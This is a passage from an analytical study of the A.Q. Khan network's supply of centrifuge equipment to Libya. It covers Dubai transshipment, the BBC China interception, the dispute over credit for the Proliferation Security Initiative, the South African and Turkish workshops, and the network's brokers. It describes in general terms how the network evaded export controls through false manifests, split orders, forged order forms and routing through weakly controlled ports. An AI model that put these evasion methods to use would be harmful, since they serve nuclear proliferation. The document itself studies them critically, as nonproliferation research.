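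The later cases involve other goods and other buyers. The middleman who offered Khan's help to Iraq in 1990 promised that he could buy any materials in the West and route them through Dubai. In 1996 Guide Oil of Dubai ordered American alumina that can be used to make ingredients for nerve gas, and tried to pass it to an Iranian purchasing agent. American officials caught the middlemen in a sting, but only after a sample had been delivered. That year the German government listed six Dubai firms as fronts for Iranian purchases of arms and nuclear technology. Between 1998 and 2001 an Indian company, NEC Engineers, shipped rocket-fuel ingredients to Dubai, and they ended up in Iraq in breach of a UN embargo.

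We can infer little from this list about how much of Dubai's trade was illicit, because Milhollin and Motz give no total to compare it with. Any port of that size would have handled some illicit shipments in 20 years. But the same method worked for a German, an Indian company and several Iranian buyers, which suggests that Khan could use a service open to anyone and needed no special arrangement with the authorities.

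### What the Khan network did there

Libya's first order, which the UN embargo of 1992 interrupted, spent years in a Dubai warehouse. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that the network had delivered only some P1 documents and components, in January 1991. Iranian scientists told the agency they had seen the stored equipment and received some of it.

Equipment ordered by one customer therefore went to another. This is a problem for any system that relies on end-user certificates, because a certificate records what a buyer declares on the day of export. Once the goods were in Dubai, the network could change the customer without telling the factory or the government that had approved the sale. The storage is better documented than most of Libya's early dealings. The IAEA had shipping papers, manufacturers' correspondence and interviews with members of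 the network, as well as the statements from Iran.

In 1994 or 1995 Khan asked Tahir to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir told the Malaysian police that he transferred them in Dubai to a merchant ship owned by an Iranian company, and that an Iranian brought the payment, about $3 million in UAE dirhams, in two briefcases (Royal Malaysia Police, *Press Release by Inspector General of Police*, 2004). The money was kept in an apartment that Khan used on his visits.

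If the two containers held all 500 of the P1 machines that Iran bought in the mid-1990s, the price was about $6,000 each:

3,000,000 ÷ 500 = 6,000.

The sum and the briefcases depend on Tahir's account. Milhollin and Motz give the same figure, but they published two weeks after the police and may have taken the figure from them. Albright and Hinderstein do support the general story, because they report that some of Iran's machines were retired from Pakistani service.

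Libya's payments were much larger and are better documented, because Libya later gave the IAEA detailed information about them. Before then, even well-informed outsiders could be badly wrong about the amounts. Daniel Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, retells a story from the memoirs of George Tenet, the CIA director. The CIA believed that Khan had charged Libya $100 million, but when it put this figure to the Libyans, they said they thought the price was $200 million.

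Tahir's company, the SMB Group, gave the network respectable cover. His family had founded it in 1980, and it sold computers. It had also sold air conditioning to Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. In his *Remarks at the National Defense University* (2004), President George W. Bush said Tahir had used SMB Computers as a front to hide the movement of centrifuge parts, and called him the network's chief financial officer, money launderer and shipping agent. A search of the company register would not have exposed SMB, because it also had an ordinary business.

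The SCOPE order involved three more Dubai firms. Gulf Technical Industries was the customer in the contract, the Desert Electrical Equipment Factory was involved in one redirected consignment, and Aryash Trading Company was involved in the four recorded shipments. The police did not report who owned Aryash or what else it traded in. Someone who investigated only one of the three firms would have found either the contract or deliveries, but not both.

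Khan and Tahir also met Libyan officials in Dubai several times between 1998 and 2002. Machine tools for Workshop 1001, the factory where Libya planned to make its own centrifuge parts, came mostly from or through Spain and Italy and passed through Dubai on their way to Libya.

Some deliveries did not need Dubai. Tahir said Khan had told him that uranium hexafluoride and a number of centrifuges were flown directly from Pakistan to Libya in 2001 and 2002. Khan had influence in Pakistan, so he did not have to satisfy a foreign exporter or its government about the destination. He did have to when the goods came from a private factory in Malaysia or Europe, and naming a buyer in Dubai was a convenient way to do it.

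### From Shah Alam to Taranto

One SCOPE consignment can be traced along nearly its whole route. According to RUSI, it was the fourth from the factory, and the company's records show that the last shipment to Aryash was in August 2003. The parts therefore spent at most a few weeks in Dubai before Tahir sent them on in five containers.

American and British intelligence already knew about the parts. Bush said agents had followed them from Malaysia to Dubai and watched workers move them onto the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship. The ship sailed through the Suez Canal towards Tripoli. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that German authorities were told of the cargo, that the shipping company was contacted, and that a US Navy vessel escorted the ship to port. The ship was less than two days from Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced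 Libya's hand*.

The ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto, in southern Italy, arriving on 4 October. According to one account that RUSI cites, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, so they did not have to search the whole cargo, and US military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse nearby.

Bush said the ship's manifest listed the containers as full of "used machine parts". US officials quoted by HeraldNet said the cargo was not on the manifest. Both statements could be true if the officials meant that nobody had declared centrifuge parts. The false description helped hide the cargo because second-hand machinery is bought around the world, and a customs officer who opened a box would have expected to find odd-looking pieces of metal.

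The network disguised this shipment only with new papers. The boxes still carried SCOPE's logo, which led the investigators straight back to Shah Alam. Albright and Hinderstein write that the network repackaged goods in Dubai, but it evidently did not always do so.

The five containers held 25,442 parts. Libya's order came to about a million, so the seizure accounted for

25,442 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 2.5 per cent.

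There were casings for 2,208 centrifuges, but a complete set of parts for that many would come to about 220,800 pieces, and less than an eighth of that number were seized. The seizure was a modest success in terms of how much equipment it kept out of Libya.

The parts were far more useful as evidence. RUSI's commentary points out that Britain and the United States could now show Libya what they knew without revealing how they had learned it. Secret talks on Libya's weapons had begun six months before the seizure, but HeraldNet reports that Libya had not yet given a date for a visit by American and British experts. The experts arrived within two weeks of the seizure.

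### What still reached Libya

The officials at Taranto missed another container of P2 components on the same ship. It "escaped the attention" of the authorities, according to an IAEA report quoted in Dawn's *West missed N-shipment for Libya from Turkey*, and arrived in Libya in March 2004. Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that an expert familiar with the investigation had told Reuters the components were assembled in Turkey and travelled through Dubai.

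Mail & Guardian (2004) reports that the ship was released and continued to Libya with the container on board. This account does not explain why a two-day voyage took five months. The container may have come ashore somewhere else first, or waited in a port.

In a press release of 20 February, before the container arrived, the Malaysian police reported Tahir's claim that the *BBC China* also carried a consignment of "aluminum casting and dynamo". Gunas Jireh, a Turkish supplier, had sent it through Dubai with a firm called TUT Shipping. This was probably the container that the IAEA wrote about, since the network relied on Turkish workshops for centrifuge motors, and a dynamo is very similar to an electric motor.

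The police thought it suspicious that the Turkish goods had been let through while the Malaysian ones were seized, and said the whole operation should be viewed with scepticism. But the officials at Taranto had a list of container numbers, and presumably let the Turkish container through simply because it was not listed. The list may have come from someone who knew SCOPE well but knew much less about Turkey. The Tinner family had signed a contract with a CIA front company that June, while Urs Tinner was still working at the factory, but no published record confirms that he supplied the numbers.

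Tahir also said that two weeks after the seizure, he arranged for electrical cabinets and voltage regulators to go through Dubai to Libya on behalf of Selim Alguadis, another Turkish supplier, and that they arrived without obstruction. This claim has less support than the one about the container, but if it is true, the network's Dubai operation was still working in the second half of October. The seizure was still secret then, even from the Malaysian police.

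Libya itself told the IAEA about the missed container of centrifuge parts. It had renounced its weapons programme three months before the container arrived, and the parts were soon shipped out again. A government that still wanted a bomb would not have reported them. David Albright called the episode a "failure of export controls", but intelligence agencies also failed, since they had watched the ship being loaded and still missed the container.

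### Who deserved the credit

Bush had announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in Krakow on 31 May 2003, four months before the seizure. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* describes it as a new way to cooperate on interdiction outside treaties and export-control groups. Its members promise to stop shipments related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whether at sea, on land or in the air. Germany and Italy were among the first eleven members.

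Condoleezza Rice, then US national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the PSI had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment aboard the *BBC China*. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, thought the seizure had played a major and perhaps decisive part in Libya's decision to disarm.

John Wolf, assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, disagreed. He told Wade Boese of the magazine Arms Control Today that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and came out of earlier efforts to track the Khan network. A foreign official who knew the operation said the same. *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (Boese 2005) also shows how the official version changed. In late May 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, was still crediting the PSI, and wrongly said the cargo came from North Korea. Four days later she called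 the initiative only a "framework for action".

Wolf's account is more convincing. He had held the relevant post, and his account fits the dates, because intelligence agencies had been working on the network for years before the PSI existed. The initiative also gave governments no new legal powers. Germany had stopped suspicious cargo in transit before 2003, and could have asked a German shipowner to change course without the PSI. The initiative may have made that request quicker to arrange, but neither side published evidence on this.

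Part of the dispute is about what counts as a PSI operation or success. Stephen Rademaker, another assistant secretary, said it was impossible to tell whether an operation among member countries was a PSI operation. *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* (Boese 2008) reports that an American official later defined a PSI success as stopping "anything from going to a proliferation destination". The *BBC China* seizure meets that definition, but so does almost every other seizure by a member country, so calling a seizure a PSI success does not show what the initiative added.

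The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank, judged that the PSI played a minor role in ending Libya's programmes, alongside years of negotiation. It considered the initiative useful against large, observable shipments, such as a boatload of centrifuges, but of little use against small ones. The *BBC China* shipment doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it filled five full-size containers but they looked like any others on the ship. They were observable only because agents had followed them from the factory.

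### Tip-offs and ordinary customs powers

The parts passed through Malaysia, Dubai and the Suez Canal without any customs service stopping them. But routine controls were hardly tested, because Malaysia had no comprehensive export controls, the UAE applied little scrutiny to re-exports, and Italy was not on the route. The case therefore does not show that intelligence works against this kind of trade and routine controls do not.

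Better controls would not necessarily have caught the shipment. Malaysia's own nuclear experts could not identify the parts from photographs, so a customs officer inspecting them had little chance. Checking the papers in Dubai was more promising. New aluminium components had arrived from a Malaysian factory, and a few weeks later goods described as "used machine parts" left for Libya in boxes with the same factory's logo. An officer could have noticed this mismatch without knowing what a centrifuge was. The network could have avoided it by describing the goods consistently, but then the papers would have linked the factory to Libya.

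Intelligence also had weaknesses. Albright and Hinderstein write that American agencies had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. But large quantities of P2 parts began reaching Libya in December 2002, the month of SCOPE's first recorded shipment, and three of the four shipments had left before anyone intervened. The agencies may not have known about them. Or they may have chosen to wait, for reasons a customs officer would not have, because an early seizure would have warned the network and could have exposed an informant.

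In practice the two usually work together. In 2008 the US government described five interceptions that it credited to the PSI, and Boese lists them:

| Date | Goods and destination | How they were stopped |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers for Iran's heavy-water reactor programme | A European government refused an export licence after an American tip. |
| November 2006 | Chromium-nickel steel plates for Iran, possibly for missiles | A third country halted them on the way and returned them to the supplier's country. |
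| February 2007 | Eight vibration test systems and eight humidity chambers for Syria | Port authorities inspected the shipment after a tip and sent it back to the United States. |
| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate, a rocket-fuel ingredient, for Iran | The ship took it to an Asian port, and the government there sent it back. |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile cargo for Syria, on a Syrian plane's planned round trip to North Korea | A country on the route refused overflight rights after an American warning. |

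At least three of the five cases began with a tip. The responses were undramatic: governments refused a licence, carried out an inspection in port or closed their airspace. In three cases the goods had already left the supplier, and a third country sent them back. Boese notes that four of the five transactions would have broken national law or a UN resolution anyway, so nobody can know whether governments would have stopped them without the PSI. The American government also chose which cases to release, and they don't show how many shipments got through.

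A country on the route can stop a shipment only if its law lets it hold goods in transit and its officials are willing to use that law. The agencies that watched the *BBC China* being loaded in Dubai did not have it stopped there. They waited until they could work through a German owner and an Italian port. None of the published accounts explains why. They may have wanted it to be clear that the goods were going to Libya, or doubted that Dubai would help.

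They had some reason for doubt. Milhollin and Motz report that in the same year 66 American high-speed electrical switches, of a type that can detonate nuclear weapons, arrived in Dubai via South Africa. The US government objected, but UAE customs officials let the switches continue to a businessman in Pakistan with long-standing ties to its military.

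## South Africa and Turkey: manufacture inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Some of the most specialised equipment for Libya came from workshops in South Africa and Turkey. South Africa joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1995 and Turkey in 2000, according to the group's own list. Although the network also used Malaysia and the UAE, which were both outside the group, weak rules alone do not explain where it operated.

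To join, both countries needed the approval of all existing members, who look at an applicant's record on export controls, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* explains. Since 1993, a new member has also had to accept both parts of the guidelines in full, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Part 1 covers equipment made specially for nuclear use, and Part 2 covers dual-use goods.

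### Krisch Engineering and Tradefin

South Africa secretly built nuclear weapons under apartheid and gave them up in the early 1990s. The programme enriched its own uranium and left behind engineers who knew how to handle uranium hexafluoride.

Gerhard Wisser, a German who had emigrated in the late 1960s, ran Krisch Engineering, a consulting firm near Johannesburg. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer, had worked for him since 1978. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* describes their history using police and court papers. In the 1980s Krisch imported equipment for the South African programme in breach of international sanctions, according to an affidavit by the country's counter-proliferation chief. Wisser's second company, in Germany, sent nuclear-related components to South Africa until the German authorities found out and revoked its export privileges.

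Wisser did not hide this work from the South African authorities, telling them in a 1984 application for a gun licence that he often carried classified documents. ISIS's *South African Documents* lists the application among the court papers, along with the indictment, Wisser's plea agreement and an affidavit by Tahir. Johan Meyer, the third man in the case, had worked in the government's enrichment programme and later owned Tradefin, an engineering firm in Vanderbijlpark, outside Johannesburg.

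Prosecutors alleged that the men had foreign customers long before Libya. Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* reports two such claims from the charge sheet. The first is that Geiges asked Meyer in the late 1980s to make part of an enrichment plant for an unnamed client, whom Meyer later identified as Pakistan. The second is that Wisser had an employee make uranium hexafluoride flow meters, which went to India. No court tested either claim at a full trial.

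The evidence for the next Pakistani order is better because Wisser confessed to it. He admitted making three autoclaves in 1994 and 1995 and exporting them in 1995. Enrichment plants use these heated vessels to turn solid uranium hexafluoride into gas. Also in 1995, as South Africa was joining the NSG, he forged order forms to get vacuum equipment from the German company Leybold Heraeus.

By Wisser's account, the Libyan project began at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Tahir asked him whether his firm could make "certain pipe work systems" and said they were for a refinery in the Emirates. Wisser told the police that he couldn't quite believe this but didn't pursue it. He was going through an expensive divorce, and Tahir was offering a commission of about $1 million. Wisser described the dinner as a chance encounter, but prosecutors dated his first technical talks in Dubai, with the former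 Leybold manager Gotthard Lerch, to July 1999.

Krisch no longer made piping, so Wisser brought in Meyer. Wisser took Meyer to Dubai a few weeks later, but Tahir refused to see him and told Wisser to relay any messages by telephone. Tahir still paid Meyer directly, and Tradefin received prepaid shipments of instruments and materials from abroad. Wisser's commission went to accounts in Zurich, Dubai and Liechtenstein.

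### What Tradefin built

Uranium hexafluoride is solid at room temperature, so an enrichment plant needs equipment that heats it into a gas, feeds the gas into the cascades at low pressure, draws off the enriched and depleted streams, and chills them back into solids. Tradefin built this system for Libya, along with the pipes to connect the centrifuges and the instruments to control them.

The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Meyer called the 18-inch stack "the beast". Wisser lent him Geiges to improve them. The finished system stood two storeys high in an open area of the factory, where any visitor could see it.

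The Los Angeles Times reported in 2004 that the system would serve 1,000 centrifuges, but prosecutors later put the number at 5,832 in the charge sheet. Their figure is more credible because they had longer to study the drawings and it is closer to what Libya ordered. A system of that size would have covered Libya's first order of 5,000 machines but not the final 10,000, and the same is true of the aluminium that SCOPE bought in Malaysia. The network may not yet have arranged all the supplies for the larger plant.

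A South African official valued the equipment at about $33 million. Wisser said that Meyer had received 38 million rand, which at the exchange rate the Mail & Guardian used was

38 ÷ 7.6 = 5 million euros.

Wisser had reason to understate the sum, and it may leave out instruments and materials the network had already paid for. According to the Mail & Guardian, an American nuclear expert reported that Wisser's work could have been critical in enabling Libya to produce enough highly enriched uranium for several weapons.

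Meyer admitted in a sworn statement that he knew the system was for a nuclear plant, whereas Malaysian regulators had struggled to say what SCOPE's aluminium rings were for. His lawyer said Meyer did not know which country would receive the system. In May 2003 two men who said they were Egyptian spent a week testing the equipment. Meyer gave them a list of questions, including who the customer was, but they did not answer. Prosecutors described an inspection by two Libyans in June 2002, so either there were two visits or one of the dates is wrong.

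The equipment was also on the NSG's Part 1 list, which includes feed and withdrawal systems designed for centrifuge plants. South Africa had therefore agreed to license its export only with formal assurances of peaceful use and IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. The network planned to get round this by describing the equipment falsely. It drew up a contract for "high purification water treatment plants" in Jordan, signed by a "Professor Tahir", and intended to ship the equipment through Mozambique.

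### The missing rotors

The network also wanted Tradefin to make the rotors for the P2. In late 2000 Gulf Technical Industries, the Dubai company that later placed the SCOPE order, sent Tradefin a flow-forming machine. The machine presses a short, thick tube against a spinning core until the tube is long and thin, which is one way to make a rotor without a weld along its side.

South African law required permits to import and export this machine. In *A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation*, the South African ambassador Abdul Samad Minty said that investigators at first looked into the machine's movement without a permit and the unlicensed production of centrifuge-plant equipment.

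Tradefin never produced a usable rotor. Albright and Hinderstein write that it tried and failed, but Meyer's lawyer said the machine sat idle for several months because the special steel was not available in South Africa. High-strength maraging steel is on the NSG's dual-use list, so export controls may have helped keep Meyer from getting it, but the lawyer did not say why it was unavailable.

In December 2001 Meyer returned the machine to Dubai. Its year in South Africa had gained the network only an extra stop in the machine's shipping history. Wisser allegedly had a message sent to Tahir: "The gift has been dispatched with DHL." American investigators later found the machine in Libya.

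SCOPE made only stationary parts, so Tahir cannot have moved the rotor work to Malaysia, although the Los Angeles Times suggests that he then moved this part of the work there.

### The raid and the sentences

After the seizure at Taranto, Wisser destroyed papers at Krisch and flew to Dubai for instructions. Prosecutors said he then texted Meyer: "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all." Meyer ignored the message. His lawyer said Meyer thought of the equipment as "a work of art", and the client who owned it still owed Meyer about 15 per cent of his fee.

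The South African authorities were slow to find the system. In December 2003 the United States asked them to look into Tradefin, but the police found only records of one machine that had been imported and returned. The whole system was then in a corner of the factory, packed into 11 shipping containers in the order the buyer would need to unpack them. Police raided the factory on 1 September 2004, almost nine months after the American request. They found about 200 tonnes of equipment, as the Mail & Guardian reported, and five trunks of designs, photographs and manuals, though they might have found little if Meyer had followed his instructions.

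The police arrested Meyer the next day. Within about a week, he had agreed to testify in return for his freedom, and the police had arrested Wisser and Geiges. Both men said they had thought the equipment was for water purification. A magistrate found that this explanation lacked "the ring of truth", given Wisser's experience in the nuclear industry.

Wisser pleaded guilty three years later. The South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction's *Conviction of Mr G Wisser for contraventions of nuclear control regulations* (2007) gives the seven counts:

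| Count | What Wisser admitted | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Importing and exporting the flow-forming machine, November 2000 to December 2001 | Libya |
| 2 | Making systems for a centrifuge plant, 1999 to 2003 | Libya |
| 4 | Trying to export those systems, 2003 | Libya |
| 7 | Making three autoclaves, 1994 to 1995 | Pakistan |
| 8 | Exporting the autoclaves, 1995 | Pakistan |
| 9 and 10 | Forging order forms for Leybold equipment, May and July 1995 | Pakistan |

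On the second count, Wisser admitted that manufacture began in 1999, but the IAEA places Libya's order for 5,000 P2 centrifuges after September 2000. The network may have started on the plant before Libya formally ordered the centrifuges.

Wisser avoided prison, though official accounts of his sentence differ slightly. The council lists suspended prison terms totalling 18 years (10, 5 and 3), plus three years of correctional supervision. US Embassy Pretoria's *AQ Khan Trial* (2007), a diplomatic cable sent on the day of the plea, counts three years of house arrest as part of the 18 and describes the other 15 as suspended. Wisser also agreed to cooperate with investigators and to forfeit about 2.8 million euros and 6 million rand. The euro amount alone was nearly three times the commission he had admitted to, although it may include profits from Pakistan.

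The state had practical reasons to accept this. The trial might have lasted three years and would have included highly sensitive evidence, according to the Mail & Guardian. DW reported that the prosecutor also mentioned Wisser's age. In February 2008 Geiges, who was gravely ill with cancer, also received a suspended sentence, of 13 years, according to the Mail & Guardian.

These punishments were light, but South Africa had laws under which it could prosecute. Its non-proliferation act dated from 1993, and Wisser was convicted of making the equipment as well as trying to export it. The Malaysian police, by contrast, found no law that SCOPE had broken. But South Africa failed to enforce its law while Tradefin was doing the work, even though the state knew Krisch well from its own secret programme.

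### The Turkish workshops

Albright and Hinderstein report that Turkish workshops imported parts from Europe and elsewhere and assembled them into centrifuge motors, power supplies and ring magnets. *Turkish authorities cannot find Dutch nuclear proliferator*, an article by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, names Elektronik Kontrol Aletleri and Eti Elektroteknik as two of the companies. They bought motors and aluminium castings in Europe, assembled them and sent them to Dubai.

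Eti's director was Güneş Cire, whom the Malaysian police called Gunas Jireh. He had known Khan since the 1960s, when both were at university in Delft in the Netherlands. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had also known them since then, owned 15 per cent of the company. Khan therefore had a friend in Turkish industry decades before Turkey joined the NSG, and this probably explains his choice of Turkey better than anything in Turkish law.

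The other Turkish supplier Tahir named was Selim Alguadis. Tahir said he shipped electrical cabinets and voltage regulators for Alguadis, which would fit the workshops' role in supplying power equipment. According to OpenSanctions' *ALGUADIS, Selim*, a US screening list describes Alguadis as associated with the Khan network, but governments can list someone without a conviction.

Assembling the parts in Turkey made their purpose harder to recognise when they were imported. A European company that sold a motor or a casting to a Turkish electrical firm was dealing with a plausible customer. The parts' purpose was much clearer after assembly, but by then the European exporter and its government were no longer involved.

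The evidence on Turkey is thinner than on South Africa, partly because the courts made so little progress. Cire died in custody in 2004. A case in Istanbul against the two companies and their owners, as well as Slebos and Urs Tinner, began that year and was still open in June 2012. Turkish officials told American diplomats that Switzerland and the Netherlands had not helped them get testimony from Tinner and Slebos. The Dutch justice ministry said it could find no request for help. The Turkish court eventually asked Interpol to help find an address for Slebos, although his business was listed in the online yellow pages.

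### The route of one motor housing

The network divided the work on a single part, the aluminium housing around a P2's motor, across several countries. SCOPE's predecessor bought the aluminium from Singapore in November 2001 and had it delivered to Switzerland. A Swiss workshop, which ISIS identifies as Kirag, machined the housings, and another part of the network then fitted the motors in Turkey. President Bush later posed with a finished housing that Libya had handed over, at Oak Ridge, a US nuclear site in Tennessee.

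| Stage | Country | In the NSG in 2001? | What an official could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the metal | Malaysia | No | An order for metal that would be delivered abroad |
| Selling the metal | Singapore | No | A trader's invoice for aluminium |
| Machining the housing | Switzerland | Yes | A precise aluminium part going to Turkey |
| Fitting the motor | Turkey | Yes | A finished motor assembly going to Dubai |
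| Transshipment | UAE | No | Turkish electrical goods on their way elsewhere |

Nothing proves that the housing in the photograph came from the November delivery, so the table shows the route for this type of part. The Dubai stop in the table is based on Stop Wapenhandel's general account of the Turkish shipments.

The two stages at which officials had the most information to act on both took place in NSG member states. The group's Part 1 list includes motor stators, the fixed parts of the motor, if they are specially made for centrifuges. Turkey should therefore have required a licence before the finished assembly left for Dubai. Enforcing that requirement would have taken an official who could recognise the part or who questioned why thousands of them were going to Dubai.

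### How membership could help the network

Albright and Hinderstein argue that NSG membership made procurement easier, because companies in South Africa and Turkey could receive goods from other members "essentially without checks" on how they might be used.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines do not favour members, and the group says it applies them to members and non-members alike. But it also says that almost all refusals have involved countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, and neither South Africa nor Turkey had such a programme by then. A licensing officer in Germany or Italy with many applications to review would naturally have spent more time on exports to Pakistan.

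Members also told one another about the sales they had refused, but not about those they had approved. If several European governments each allowed a harmless-looking sale to the same Turkish workshop, none of them had to tell the others. A country's good reputation therefore helped the network both because sales there were more likely to be approved and because approved sales produced no warning to other members.

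Wisser's forgeries suggest that "essentially without checks" is a little too strong. He probably would not have forged order forms for the Leybold equipment if nobody had wanted to see them. Leybold or the German authorities presumably asked for evidence of a customer, and a plausible order form from South Africa, a trusted country, was enough to satisfy them. A phone call to the supposed customer might have exposed the forgery.

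### Counting the 13 states

The IAEA named 13 states where companies or individuals made or shipped equipment for the P2 order. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of joining dates shows which of those states were members when Libya placed the order.

| State | Joined the NSG |
|---|---|
| Germany | 1974 |
| Japan | 1974 |
| Italy | 1978 |
| Switzerland | 1978 |
| Spain | 1988 |
| South Africa | 1995 |
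| South Korea | 1995 |
| Turkey | 2000 |
| Liechtenstein | Not a member |
| Malaysia | Not a member |
| Pakistan | Not a member |
| Singapore | Not a member |
| United Arab Emirates | Not a member |

Eight of the 13 (62 per cent) were members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Turkey is the only uncertain case. The list gives the year it joined but not the month, and any Turkish work that began in 1999, the year Tradefin's work began, would have predated its membership. Liechtenstein could arguably count as a ninth member because it shares a customs territory with Switzerland.

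The count disproves the idea that the network relied only on countries outside the group. It does not show that joining the group made a country more likely to supply Libya. By the end of 2000 the NSG had 39 members, out of roughly 190 states in the world. The share of each group on the IAEA's list was

members: 8 ÷ 39 ≈ 21 per cent

non-members: 5 ÷ 151 ≈ 3 per cent.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were about six times as likely as non-members to appear in the network, but they also had most of the world's advanced factories. A network that needs precision machine tools will buy them in Germany, Japan or Switzerland whatever the export rules are. A fair comparison would need non-members with similar industries, and there were few.

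The IAEA's list also counts each country once, whether it supplied a single order of valves or a large share of the plant. It does not separate companies that knew what they were making from those a customer had deceived, or equipment makers from firms that only shipped the equipment. Malaysia, which supplied tens of thousands of simple parts, therefore counts the same as South Africa, which built a single feed and withdrawal system that never left the factory. But Libya could not have put any gas through its centrifuges without that system or a replacement.

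## The brokers: arranging supply across several jurisdictions

The factories in Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey had little to do with one another. Brokers, usually working from another country, found them, told each one what to make and where to send it, and arranged the payments. The best-known were B.S.A. Tahir, Peter Griffin, Gotthard Lerch and Friedrich Tinner. Some also made or shipped goods, but the network depended on them mainly for their contacts.

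### What a broker did

A broker first had to find a company with the right machines and a reason to accept the work, such as a high price. In *Shopping for Bombs*, a talk about his book on the network, Corera (2006) describes Khan's early buyers offering perhaps $1,500 for a part priced at $1,000. The broker then split the order so that no company saw the whole machine, and gave each one an innocent explanation. SCOPE was told that its parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Wisser was told that the order was for a refinery.

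Paperwork supported these stories. Marco Tinner, who ran the family's companies, said he received an end-user certificate for each of Tahir's early orders, so a Swiss inspector checking his files would have found a named customer and a stated use. But Marco Tinner also told Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court that Tahir had instructed him in 1997 to use code names, which is hard to reconcile with an ordinary sale.

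The factories also needed usable drawings and people who could follow them. The Tinners admitted to redrawing old blueprints of P1 and P2 parts, translating manuals from English into German, and training mechanics in Dubai and Turkey. For the training, they built modules for testing centrifuges in groups of 9 and 19. Unlike the modules, the drawings and lessons did not have to cross a border as cargo.

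Payments took a different route from the goods. According to Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, the judges had evidence that the Tinners received 25.6 million Swiss francs, including 22.5 million from Tahir. When the judges asked about accounts in Liechtenstein and elsewhere, the Tinners mostly said they could not remember them.

Brokers could also start deals themselves. In 1987, Iran bought its first centrifuge designs in a Dubai hotel room for about $3 million. Several European businessmen were there, but Khan was not. Corera says the businessmen seem to have driven the deal and that Khan received less than a quarter of the money.

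### Peter Griffin and Libya's machine shop

Tahir told the Malaysian police that Griffin drew up the plan for Workshop 1001, where Libya meant to make some of its own centrifuge parts. According to the Inspector General of Police, Tahir also said that Griffin supplied an Italian furnace and, in about 2001 or 2002, a lathe, and that he twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to run the lathe.

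The workshop was for making parts that Libya could not get from abroad, probably including the P2 rotor. The network had delivered no rotors for the main order, but Libya had bought "a large stock of maraging steel", according to an IAEA report quoted in *Pakistani Said to Have Given Libya Uranium*. If Libya had learned to make rotors from that steel, foreign governments would have had no rotor shipments to intercept.

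Griffin was a British citizen who lived in France and had business interests in Dubai. If Tahir's account is right, he could have arranged all this without sending anything out of Britain or France, so a law that covered only exports from those countries would not have applied to him. Spain and Italy could require licences for the machines, but their exporters were selling to a buyer in Dubai, where controls were weak.

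Britain did have one law based on citizenship. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act of December 2001 made it a crime for a British citizen anywhere in the world to help someone develop a nuclear weapon, if he knew or had reason to believe he was doing so. It could have covered a lathe supplied in 2002 but not one supplied earlier in 2001, and Tahir was vague about the date. Prosecutors would also have had to prove what Griffin knew about the workshop.

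No country ever prosecuted Griffin, so the allegations against him remain untested. His son Paul, who had taken over Gulf Technical Industries, denied in early 2004 that either of them had done anything illegal. His denial may be true even if Tahir described the events correctly, because Griffin had always said that he kept within the export rules of the day. Tahir was also under police investigation and had an interest in sharing the blame.

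### Tahir's detention without trial

Tahir, a Sri Lankan citizen, coordinated the suppliers for Khan, so prosecuting him would probably have revealed more about the network than prosecuting anyone else. But the Malaysian police had already concluded that no Malaysian law covered the parts SCOPE made, which left little to charge him with. Dawn's *Malaysia silent on fate of middleman* (2004) reported that he was still free the day after the police published his statements.

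In May 2004 the Malaysian authorities detained Tahir under the *Internal Security Act 1960*, a law meant for a different purpose, which also dealt with quasi-military organisations and illegal military drilling. Its preventive detention powers let the government hold someone indefinitely without charge or trial. The home minister, Syed Hamid Albar, later told parliament that Tahir's activities threatened national security and the economy. According to Malaysiakini's *Tahir's arrest averted economic sanctions*, the minister also said the network could have put Malaysia in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and UN resolutions.

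Malaysia released Tahir on 6 June 2008. The Taipei Times (2008) reported that the minister now said Tahir was not a threat and that "we have investigated what we need to investigate". The minister did not say whether the investigators had found him innocent. Tahir could not leave Malaysia for the time being and had to report to the police every week. GMI (2008), a Malaysian movement against the Internal Security Act, pointed out that the same minister had previously called him a threat. That statement became public on 7 May, a month before the release.

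The detention did keep Tahir available to foreign investigators. German investigators obtained his statements through a request for legal assistance, and Swiss prosecutors questioned him by telephone. He said all of Khan's contractors knew their goods were for Libya's centrifuge programme, a claim that was damaging to both Lerch and the Tinners.

But the Bundesstrafgericht could not treat his statements as witness testimony, because the judges found no sign in the files that anyone had formally sworn him in. A trial in Malaysia might have produced sworn evidence and tested it by cross-examination. Instead, he was detained for four years and never charged, and other countries had only his account.

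### Gotthard Lerch's two trials

Lerch, a German engineer who lived in Switzerland, worked for the vacuum company Leybold-Heraeus from 1972 to 1985. He told a German court that he met Khan in 1976, when a Pakistani delegation visited the company, and that he later travelled to Pakistan twice a year to give technical advice. US Consulate Frankfurt's *Defendant Testifies on Relationship with A.Q. Khan in Export Control Trial* (2008) records that he denied knowing what the sales were really for. In the 1980s he was also suspected of misappropriating blueprints from Urenco, though DW notes that no court convicted him.

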